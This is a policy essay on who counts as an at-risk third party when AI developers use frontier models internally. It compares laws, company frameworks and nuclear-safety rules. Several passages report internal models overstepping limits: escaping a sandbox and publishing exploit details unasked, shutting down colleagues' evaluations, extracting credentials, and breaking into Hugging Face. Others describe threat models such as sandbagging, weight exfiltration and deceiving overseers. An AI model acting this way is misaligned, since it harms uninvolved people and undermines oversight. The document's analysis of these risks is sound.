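# Who counts as an at-risk third party when AI developers use frontier models internally

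## Internal deployment and the people it can harm

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model within the organisation that developed it, whether or not that organisation ever releases the model. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use them to write code, run experiments, produce training data and test other models. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold within six months, according to *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a July 2026 news article in Transformer.

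Anyone who wants to limit the risk from internal deployment has to say whose risk counts. A limit might protect only outsiders, or it might also protect the accountants and cleaners in the same building, or even the researchers who run the model. This choice can determine whether a particular use is tolerable.

Researchers disagree about whether a model must be available only to its developer to count as internally deployed. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively" to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same definition but also require the system to be in operation, which excludes tools that engineers are still building. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose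 About Internal Deployments?*, reject "exclusively" because a developer can sell a model to the public and also use it to work on its own training code. They count a model as internally deployed if it does work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as AI research, evaluations or the generation of training data.

The broader reading is better for counting who could get hurt, because a model with write access to a company's servers can do the same damage through them after it goes on sale as before. Papers also differ in how they use the word "deployment", which in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) refers to the act of releasing a system.

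### How internal use differs from release

The most obvious difference is that developers have their best models before anyone else does, though the gap varies a lot. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, as Stix and colleagues note. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before release, though OpenAI may have had it for longer. Some models may never be released. The company Safe Superintelligence has announced that its one product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that every model it builds before then will stay internal.

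Internal models also often lack the safeguards of the public version. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but for research they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. According to Kwon and Casper, the reasoning is that the company controls the environment and knows its users, so it can accept more risk in return for better performance. This reasoning justifies accepting risk to the company and to people who agreed to work with the model, but not to anyone else.

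Customers use a model through a metered, logged interface, but inside the company the model may be able to read the private codebase, write experimental code and launch training runs. It may also operate close to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Outsiders can't easily establish how much access companies grant, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of their account was speculative.

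One well-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and even then gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

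Anthropic expected the model to be strong and, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before opening a model to wide internal use, to check whether it might damage internal infrastructure. The company still recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It later admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed those versions. Some effects reached beyond internal infrastructure. In one test, an early version broke out of a sealed-off computer as the tester had asked, then posted details of its exploit on public-facing websites without being asked. Another early version put an internal user's technical material on a public page against the user's intent.

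Outsiders are badly placed to protect themselves against harm from an internal model because they may not know it exists. People can learn about a released product from user reports, independent research and press coverage, but Kwon and Casper observe that news of an internal model gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it.

### The people at risk

Ordered roughly by distance from the model, the people and organisations that internal deployment could harm are these:

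1. Involved staff: employees and contractors whose assigned work is to train, test, run or use the model in question. An Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that had stopped giving useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including those of all the other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. The harm here was lost work, and it fell on colleagues who had asked for nothing.
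2. Uninvolved staff: people who work on the developer's site but whose assigned work does not concern the model, such as those in finance, reception and cleaning. Early versions of Mythos Preview extracted credentials for messaging services from computer memory. A model that did this in an ordinary office system could open a receptionist's private messages or a cleaner's payroll record. (That last step is hypothetical.)
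3. Resident contractors and visitors, who are on site but work for someone else. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two recent cases. One staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and people from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Their notes and devices could come within reach of a misbehaving model much as an employee's could. This group will probably grow, since the heads of both companies have promised to host evaluators with employee-like access.
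4. Companies whose systems the model can reach. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, became the standard example in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test broke into its systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the event in Transformer to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers.
5. The general population, most of whom have no dealings with the developer. An insider might use an unfiltered model to develop a biological weapon, and the people who then fell ill could be anywhere.

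Some people are hard to place on this list. Anthropic recruits crowd workers through outside platforms to attack its models and find weaknesses. Those who test a given model are involved staff by the definition above, but they may never visit the site. The line between involved and uninvolved staff can also be unclear. Stix and colleagues distinguish companies that open an internal model to everyone from those that restrict it to chosen teams or to the leadership. Where everyone has access, an accountant who builds spreadsheets with the model is arguably using it as part of her assigned work. If that makes her involved, only the few staff who never use a computer would count as uninvolved.

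The terms "third party" and "member of the public", which come from law and safety rules, don't settle these cases. A third party is a person or organisation that is neither the developer nor a participant in the activity, and in liability law it is someone who can claim for harm from that activity. Hugging Face clearly qualifies, but it is open to argument whether a receptionist in the lobby "participates" in training a model. A member of the public is someone a safety rule protects with stricter limits because they are outside the hazardous work, but each rule defines who is outside differently.

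### Two routes to harm

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to either a model acting on its own or an insider misusing it.

A model that acts on its own might deliberately underperform in a safety test, copy its weights out of the company or tamper with the training of its successor. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with privileged access, might steal the model, alter it or use it to attack a target, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government or a criminal group. Delaney and colleagues assess the means, motive and opportunity of both. For the model, this involves measuring its capabilities, setting up situations where it could misbehave, and checking what permissions it has and how it is monitored. Assessing the insider involves asking how much more help the internal model gives than a public one,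 how the company vets its people and who has access to what.

Both routes can end in sabotaged AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, or the loss of the model's weights to someone outside the company. Sabotage first harms the developer's own researchers and later reaches the public through the models they build. Most victims of misuse or theft would probably be people outside the company.

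Much of what has happened fits this scheme poorly. Delaney and colleagues exclude plain failures of ability, such as wrong code on a task that was too hard, and focus on intentional or goal-directed harm. But after a substantial investigation, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been trying to finish its users' tasks by means nobody wanted, and had no hidden goal of its own. Such reckless acts are neither failures of ability nor betrayals, but the distinction hardly matters to someone whose evaluation vanished, and a count of victims should treat them as cases of a model acting on its own.

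The routes also overlap, because an employee can do damage without meaning to. Kwon and Casper point out that a badly designed prompt can steer an internal system towards harm just as a malicious one can. The researcher who wanted to end a single evaluation was, in a small way, the source of harm to colleagues.

Staff are a source of risk as well as its possible victims, and these roles call for conflicting safety measures. A company guards against insiders by vetting them, logging what they do and telling them less, but it protects staff from a hazard by telling them more. How it classifies staff also affects both risks. Suppose a company gives an office worker access to a powerful internal model and reclassifies her as involved. This adds one more person who could misuse the model and, if the company's rules allow involved staff to bear more risk, also lowers her protection.

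### Thresholds and the people they count

Developers and regulators try to cap these risks with two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity may not go ahead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, and AI developers use it in place of a direct estimate of risk. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. The company judged that Mythos Preview did not cross this threshold, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

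Whether an activity exceeds a risk threshold can depend on whose injuries are counted. In a hypothetical case, an analyst puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 and expects it to seriously hurt 40 people, 38 of whom work for the developer. The threshold allows a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000 for any event that seriously hurts ten or more people. Counting everyone puts the risk at ten times the limit, so the activity must stop. If only people outside the developer count, the accident hurts two people, the threshold doesn't apply and the work goes ahead.

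That rule limits societal risk, the yearly chance of an event that harms many people at once. Individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies or is seriously hurt because of the activity, depends even more on which person you consider. If the developer has 500 staff, all equally exposed, each faces a chance of 0.001 × 38/500, or about 1 in 13,000 a year. If the two outsiders could be any of a million people, each of the million faces a chance of 0.001 × 2/1,000,000, or 1 in 500 million a year.

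The population that a capability threshold protects is harder to identify, because it was determined earlier, when somebody decided which harms the threshold should prevent. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers' safety frameworks as methods for managing large-scale risks to "public safety and national security". An accident that hurt 38 employees and two passers-by would probably be too small to count as a large-scale risk, and the employees might not count as "the public".

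A model's capability also doesn't fully determine who is in danger. The same model poses different risks behind a public interface with its refusals intact than it does with its refusals removed and free access to the company's servers. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved released model on essentially every measure it had, but also the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because people give a more capable model more freedom and watch it less. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* likewise acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

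Nobody has settled where either kind of threshold should lie. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts in 2024, started from the observation that it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still lists as an open question how developers could apply their risk acceptance criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Comparison will be difficult in any case as long as two companies can both call a risk "low" while counting different people as at risk.

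Anyone who sets such a limit has to decide three things. The first is who belongs in which group, and the accountant and the visiting evaluator are the hard cases. The second is what limit protects each group, in particular whether people who chose the work may bear more risk than people who didn't. The third is what rules on access and training follow. These include the exposure boundary, which separates the people or systems a hazard may reach from those it must not reach, and the access zones, which are sets of rooms, systems or permissions open only to people who meet stated conditions.

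Each decision depends on the one before it. If the cleaners count as members of the public, the developer has to keep their exposure within the public's limit, which may mean keeping their personnel records off any system the model can access. If they count as staff who accept some risk, the developer may be allowed to expose them to more, but it then has to tell them what the risk is.

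## How AI laws and company policies count people now

Most frontier AI laws set a minimum number of victims without specifying who they must be, so the company's own employees count the same as anyone else. In practice, employees still go uncounted, usually because too few of them are at risk to reach the minimum or because the law doesn't cover how the harm happens.

### What the state laws treat as a catastrophe

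*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets criteria for both size and cause.

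On size, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. On cause, the incident must involve a model that does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
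- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't qualify the word "people", so any 51 injured people satisfy the size test, whether they are employees, neighbours or a mixture. A developer that expected an accident to seriously injure 45 of its own staff and six passers-by couldn't leave out the staff to get under the limit.

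The developer's own property seems to count too. SB 53 covers tangible and intangible property and excludes only lost equity value, such as a fall in the share price of a company the model hacked. A model that destroyed more than $1 billion worth of its developer's data centres would therefore meet the size test even if no one else's property was damaged.

The test of cause excludes some victims who would meet the test of size. An insider who directs an internal model through a cyberattack is supervising it, so the victims count only if the model also helped with a weapon or evaded control. Accidents also fit the test poorly, because crimes such as murder and theft require intent. If a model injured 60 people through the kind of recklessness that Mythos Preview showed, the developer and the state could dispute whether it had "evaded" anyone's control.

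The governor of New York signed the final amendment to the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but this condition does not limit where the victims are.

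Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definition in Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, as "virtually identical" to the other two. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms this, with the same figures, three causes and unqualified "people".

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a catastrophe more narrowly than California does. It keeps the same figures but leaves out a model's evasion of control as a cause, so a model that slipped its developer's control and accidentally injured 60 people could count as a catastrophe in California but not in Connecticut. It also defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access that impairs data or systems, which excludes a model that only copied files. The narrower definition matters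 less than it might because Connecticut uses it only in its whistleblower rules.

### Whether an incident that injures only staff would qualify

Developers have to plan for catastrophic risks and report "critical safety incidents", a separate category that involves much smaller numbers of people. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois repeat.

| What happens | Harm required | If only staff are hurt |
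|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the model weights, or their modification or removal | One death or bodily injury | Qualifies |
| Loss of control of the model | One death or bodily injury | Qualifies |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Qualifies from 51 casualties, or at the property figure |
| The model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | None | Qualifies whether or not anyone is hurt |

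So an incident that injures only staff can qualify, and one injured employee is enough if the cause was a loss of control or interference with the weights. The injury doesn't have to be serious. Suppose an internal model escapes its restrictions, interferes with the building's doors and breaks a receptionist's wrist. The developer would have to report the incident whether or not she worked with the model.

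Whether the injury is reportable again depends on its cause, and none of these laws defines "loss of control". If the model had permission to operate the doors but did so badly, the developer could argue that it never lost control and that the same broken wrist therefore isn't reportable.

Most of the known harm from internal models hasn't been bodily. A researcher whose evaluations disappeared has no injury to report, and neither does an employee whose credentials a model extracted. A break-in at an outside company, like the one at Hugging Face, would be reportable only if it led to injury through one of the first two causes in the table, amounted to a catastrophe, or involved the model deceiving its developer in the way the law describes. The reporting rules therefore cover a receptionist's injured wrist but could exclude a company's $500 million loss.

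In California, developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. In New York and Illinois, they have 72 hours after they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

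None of these laws gives an injured person a claim of her own. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue. All three leave her rights under other laws intact.

### Internal use and the meaning of "third party"

The state laws use the phrase "third party" mainly in their definitions of "deploy", and it doesn't identify whom the laws protect from harm. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. Illinois also excludes giving a third party the model mainly to research it.

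An outside evaluator, such as the METR staff member who tested Anthropic's monitoring systems, therefore seems to be a third party whose access doesn't amount to deployment. A resident contractor is harder to classify. If an outside accounting firm uses an unreleased model to prepare the developer's books, rather than to evaluate or develop the model, the developer may have deployed it without putting it on sale. The laws don't define "third party" or settle whether a subsidiary counts as one. They define "affiliate", but mainly to add up a corporate group's revenue.

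The distinction matters because deployment triggers the duty to publish a transparency report, with summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk if it is a large one. A model that stays inside the company never triggers that duty. California and New York regulate its use in other ways:

- A large developer's published safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
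- The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally".
- The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- The state's form for reporting an incident must ask whether internal use was involved.

Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to how long the company has used the model, how many people use it or how much the company relies on its output. They also note that the quarterly documents are summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and that the regulators have no independent way to check them.

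People endangered by an internal model are unlikely to see even the summaries. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know, and it exempts the summaries from public records requests. It does not require the developer to share them with staff who work with the model.

The threshold of more than 50 people also applies to these duties. A risk that an internal model might kill 20 employees and nobody else would fall outside the legal definition, as would a risk of killing 20 people across the street. The law counts people regardless of where they work, so it includes staff, but it gives no special protection to a small number of people close to the hazard.

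A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have left a larger gap because it defines deployment as releasing a system outside the developer's custody. According to Kwon and Casper, the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment wouldn't apply to a company that kept its model in-house, though the company would still have to supply information on request.

### Which employees may raise the alarm

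Unlike the harm definitions, the whistleblower rules distinguish between groups of staff. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish these employees for raising certain concerns with the authorities or with managers who can act on those concerns. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on what it has done about a report.

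SB 53's whistleblower protection depends on an employee's responsibility for safety, not on whether they work with the model. A researcher who trains the model every day but has no responsibility for safety may not be covered. A security engineer who guards the weights may be covered, even if they have never used the model. Accountants and cleaners normally wouldn't be. On the wording, a visiting evaluator wouldn't be covered either, because they aren't an employee of the developer, though they may know more about the danger than any of these staff. Employees who aren't covered keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53.

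To make a disclosure, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger "to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. Suppose she learns that a model could seriously injure 60 of her colleagues in one building and nobody outside it. This can be a catastrophic risk because it exceeds the threshold of 50 people. Whether it is also a danger to *public* health or safety depends on whether her colleagues count as part of the public.

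None of the four state laws includes "public" or "member of the public" among its definitions for frontier AI, and none of those definitions settles whether on-site staff count as members of the public. A court might well read "public health or safety" broadly enough to cover the people in a full office building, but a cautious employee would have to risk a narrower reading or also find a breach of the transparency rules to report.

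SB 53 uses "member of the public" for someone who may report an incident, not someone who may be harmed by it. The Office of Emergency Services must set up a channel for reports from developers and members of the public. It must review the developers' reports but may choose whether to review the others. An injured receptionist isn't the developer, so she would presumably report as a member of the public. If she didn't count as one, she would have no way to use the channel. That would be an odd result, which is a reason to read the phrase broadly, at least in this clause.

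Whistleblower protections vary in the other states. Illinois uses California's definition of a covered employee and the same two grounds for disclosure. Its bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Connecticut's law protects covered employees who report a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but doesn't include a breach of transparency rules as a second ground. The question about the 60 colleagues would therefore matter more in Connecticut, although the state's general whistleblower statute still protects every employee.

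### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also uses both a definition based on large-scale harm and one that a single injury can satisfy. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effect must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. An accident confined to one developer's offices would be unlikely to meet this definition, even if it badly hurt people there.

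A "serious incident", by contrast, includes any incident in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, so the death of one employee would qualify. The definition also includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover an employee whose private messages a model had read, whom the American definitions wouldn't cover.

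Providers of systemic-risk models can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Kwon and Casper report that the Code requires incident reporting throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it. The Code requires detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when the company places it on the market. It also lets each company define its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper worry that companies will treat internal environments as less risky and apply weaker safeguards there. A company could also write criteria that ignore risks to its own staff.

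All of this assumes that the Act applies to internal models, which lawyers and researchers dispute. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) introduces a memorandum on the question, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out possible readings on both sides.

The argument for coverage starts with the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's own use. That would cover internal systems, but the Act's scope clause for general-purpose *models* mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, helps to extend coverage to internal models by providing that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies normally have to connect an internal model to tools and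 infrastructure before it can do useful work, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most working internal models would fall under the Act this way.

The main argument against coverage comes from the same recital. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use does not affect the rights of natural persons. The recital also excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A developer could argue that this second exclusion covers a model that only helps to build its successor.

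There are good replies to this. A model that writes code for next year's commercial product is arguably essential to providing it. A model that runs the company's servers as well as its experiments isn't used solely for research. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act's separate exemption for systems built solely for scientific research also shouldn't cover the acceleration of commercial model development. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", which seems to override the exception for internal processes for the most capable models. The case for coverage looks stronger for those models, but a recital can only guide how courts read the Act, and Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries as untested.

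The exception for internal processes is also one of the few provisions in frontier AI rules that refer to two groups of people. "Third parties" are the people who receive the company's products, which probably excludes its employees, while "natural persons" are all human beings, including employees. A company that let an internal model rank its staff for dismissal could therefore affect the rights of natural persons and lose the exception, even if nobody outside the company noticed.

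### What the companies' own frameworks count

The large developers began writing safety frameworks before any law required them to. They revise these frameworks often, so the wording below comes from the versions named.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the most precise about the size of harm, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also refers to "severe harm" but without giving a number. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) covers "catastrophic" outcomes, which it describes as large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible.

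None of these definitions mentions employees, but the omission makes little difference because the thresholds are so high. "Thousands" means at least 2,000 people, about 40 times the threshold in California's law, and an accident inside one office building could hardly injure that many. Staff would count as victims of a pandemic or power grid collapse, but only as a small part of the general population.

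Internal use has its own trigger in some of the frameworks:

- OpenAI's 2025 version required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. It also covered significant agents that the company used only internally, if they were a substantial advance on earlier systems.
- Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews in 2025 to large-scale internal deployments of models that had reached its thresholds for automating AI research.
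- Anthropic's versions of 2024 and 2025 required stronger security for the weights once a model crossed certain thresholds, whether or not the company released it. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview went beyond the security of the weights.
- Meta's 2025 framework restricted a "high" risk model to a core research team. For a "critical" risk model, it called for a halt to development and limited access to a small number of experts.

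Meta's rule comes closest to sorting staff into groups. It limits access to a dangerous model to a few specialists, roughly as a hazardous site limits entry to its restricted areas. But Meta's restriction is meant to prevent theft and misuse, and the framework doesn't discuss what risk the specialists who keep access may bear.

California's SB 53 has made the wording of company frameworks more important. Large developers must now publish a framework that deals with catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a threshold of thousands of victims is no longer enough on its own. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require a framework to limit the risk to a company's cleaners, but the Attorney General could enforce such a limit if the company included one.

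### Workplace law

Ordinary workplace law protects people in the small numbers that frontier AI rules mostly ignore. It also sorts them by who employs them.

In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires each employer to keep its workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill its employees or do them serious physical harm. The clause sets no minimum number of victims and applies whether or not an employee is involved with the hazard, so it covers a receptionist as well as a researcher. Employers owe this duty only to their own employees, not to visitors or the general population. An inspector could easily show that a faulty power supply in a server room is a recognised hazard, but would find it harder to show this for a model that might one day interfere with the building's controls.

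California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces workplace safety through its own programme. Its Labor Code requires employers to give employees a safe workplace. Where several employers share a site, the state can cite the company that created or controlled a hazard as well as the employer of the workers endangered by it. A developer could therefore be responsible for a hazard in its canteen that endangers a catering firm's staff.

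British law also gives employers a duty to people they don't employ. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work. Section 3 requires them to run their business so that it doesn't expose other people who may be affected to risks to their health or safety. Section 3 covers contract cleaners, visiting evaluators and passers-by. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords upheld a chemical plant operator's conviction under that section after a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at the plant.

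Section 3 extends to risks to people outside the site, even if no one is injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over legionella bacteria in a cooling system. The prosecution hadn't shown that the bacteria had reached anyone outside, but the court held that the possibility of danger was enough. The section covers only health and safety, so it wouldn't help a company that lost data or a researcher who lost a week's work.

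Both British duties require an employer to do only what is "reasonably practicable". An employer may weigh the cost and trouble of a precaution against the risk it would remove, both for its own staff and for outsiders. If a developer moved its cleaners from its own payroll to a cleaning firm's, section 3 would cover them instead of section 2, but the developer would still owe them the same general standard of protection.

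## How nuclear and space-launch rules classify people on a hazardous site

Workplace law classifies people mainly by who employs them. American nuclear rules classify them by their assigned duties, and launch rules by whether they are supporting the launch in question. Both the nuclear and launch rules set stricter numerical limits for some groups than for others, which no frontier AI law has done. The regulators who wrote them had to classify secretaries, taxi drivers, janitors and the security guards of neighboring companies, and an AI developer has to classify much the same people.

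### Assigned duties in the nuclear rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States, measures radiation dose in rem, a unit adjusted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do to the body. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. Part 20 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 20) lets a licensed site add up to 5 rem a year for an adult worker, but only 0.1 rem for a member of the public.

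The dose limit for a worker is fifty times the limit for a member of the public, and the definitions in section 20.1003 determine which limit applies. The NRC's *Radiation Protection Requirements* (1995) introduced wording that defines a member of the public as any individual "except when that individual is receiving an occupational dose". An occupational dose is one that a person receives in the course of employment in which their assigned duties involve exposure to radiation or radioactive material.

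Because of the word "when", the same person can change groups within a day. The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers*, a set of staff answers about the rules, gives the example of a nuclear plant worker who isn't a member of the public at work but becomes one again at home. If a release from the plant reached her home, the dose she received there would count towards the public limit.

Whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires someone to be trained does not depend on who employs them. During the 1995 rulemaking, Columbia Gas suggested limiting the training duty to people who worked for the licence holder or its contractors. The NRC refused because its own representatives and those of INPO, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants, often needed training but worked for neither. The METR and Redwood Research staff who have tested systems inside AI companies are in a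 similar position.

Before the 1995 change, a member of the public who entered a restricted area, where the licensee limits access to protect people from radiation, was subject to the workers' dose limit just because of where they were. The NRC considered this a mistake and removed location from the definition of occupational dose. It gave delivery people as an example of those who might occasionally enter a restricted area without becoming workers. A clerk can likewise have a desk in a restricted area and remain a member of the public, as long as her duties don't involve exposure to radiation.

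The National Institute of Standards and Technology criticized the new test, calling the definition of occupational dose vague and suggesting that licensees should have to identify the individuals subject to the higher limit. The NRC replied that licensees already had to designate each person as either occupationally exposed or a member of the public. Another commenter asked who assigns the duties, and the NRC answered that the licensee does, directly or indirectly.

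So the company that creates the hazard also decides, at least initially, who may be exposed to more of it. The definition limits that choice, because the company can't classify accountants as radiation workers if they only do accounting. But the company also writes the job descriptions, which gives it some control over who meets the definition.

### Restricted and controlled areas

Part 20 divides the land around a source of radiation into restricted, controlled and unrestricted areas. A controlled area lies outside the restricted area but inside the site boundary, and the licensee can limit access to it for any reason. The licensee doesn't limit access to an unrestricted area. Since 1995, the public dose limit has applied to members of the public in all three areas.

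If the limit is the same everywhere, it isn't obvious why anyone needs a controlled area. The NRC also questioned the need and proposed abolishing the category, partly because the rules didn't explain when to call an area controlled rather than restricted. Power companies and their trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected that rewriting procedures and retraining staff would cost between $10,000 and $100,000 per plant without making anyone safer.

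They also had a practical argument. Plants have places where radiation sometimes exceeds 2 millirem in an hour, the limit for an unrestricted area, but where the company can easily stop anyone from staying long enough to reach the yearly public limit. Reaching that limit would take 50 hours at a steady 2 millirem an hour. A courier can therefore pass through such a place every day, but nobody covered by the public limit can be stationed there permanently.

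The NRC kept the controlled area in its rules and left it optional. State regulators had voted unanimously against keeping it because they saw little use for it at sites that only handle radioactive materials. Both sides had a point, since a controlled area gives the licensee a way to manage how long people stay near the hazard but doesn't change the dose limit for anyone in it.

### Hard cases

People who work near the hazard but whose jobs don't involve it are difficult to classify. Question 26 in the NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* covers eleven such cases. Outside restricted areas, it classifies people by whether their duties are "closely and frequently connected" to the licensed activity.

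At a nuclear plant, the public limits normally apply to secretaries in an administrative building inside the controlled area, construction workers building a second reactor there, employees of a coal- or gas-fired plant on the same site, and a pregnant taxi driver who drops off passengers. Some of these people spend all day on the site and may work for the licensee, but that does not make them radiation workers.

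The hospital cases show more clearly that a person's duties, rather than their employer, determine which limits apply. The occupational limits cover an emergency nurse who often accompanies patients to the nuclear medicine department. They also cover an outside technician who comes every week to maintain the department's cameras, although the hospital doesn't employ him. A hospital maintenance man who repairs the department's ventilation ducts during working hours stays under the public limits because his duties are only remotely and infrequently connected to the radioactive material.

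A secretary at a company that uses radiation to take images of industrial parts does only administrative tasks, but her desk is in the delivery bay, beside a shielded room where the company does some of this imaging. The NRC staff put her under the occupational limits, on the assumption that her desk has to be there. A colleague who often drops in to use her telephone for personal calls counts as a member of the public, as does a temp from an affiliated company who collects parcels from the same bay.

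The secretary's case is hard to reconcile with a test based on duties, because her typing does not involve radiation. The staff seem to reason that if the job requires her to sit beside the source, exposure is part of the job. "Assigned duties" can be read this way, but this reading makes classification depend on location again, and a licensee could use it to reclassify anyone whose desk is inconvenient to move.

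The advice on secretaries at the nuclear plant has a similar weakness. If radiation from the turbine building is likely to push them over the public limit, the NRC staff advise the licensee to treat their doses as occupational. The secretaries would then lose the lower limit just when it would have protected them. The licensee doesn't have to ask whether they agree to this, but it must decide whether to monitor them. It should also instruct them, have real control over what they do in the area and tell them that the higher limit applies.

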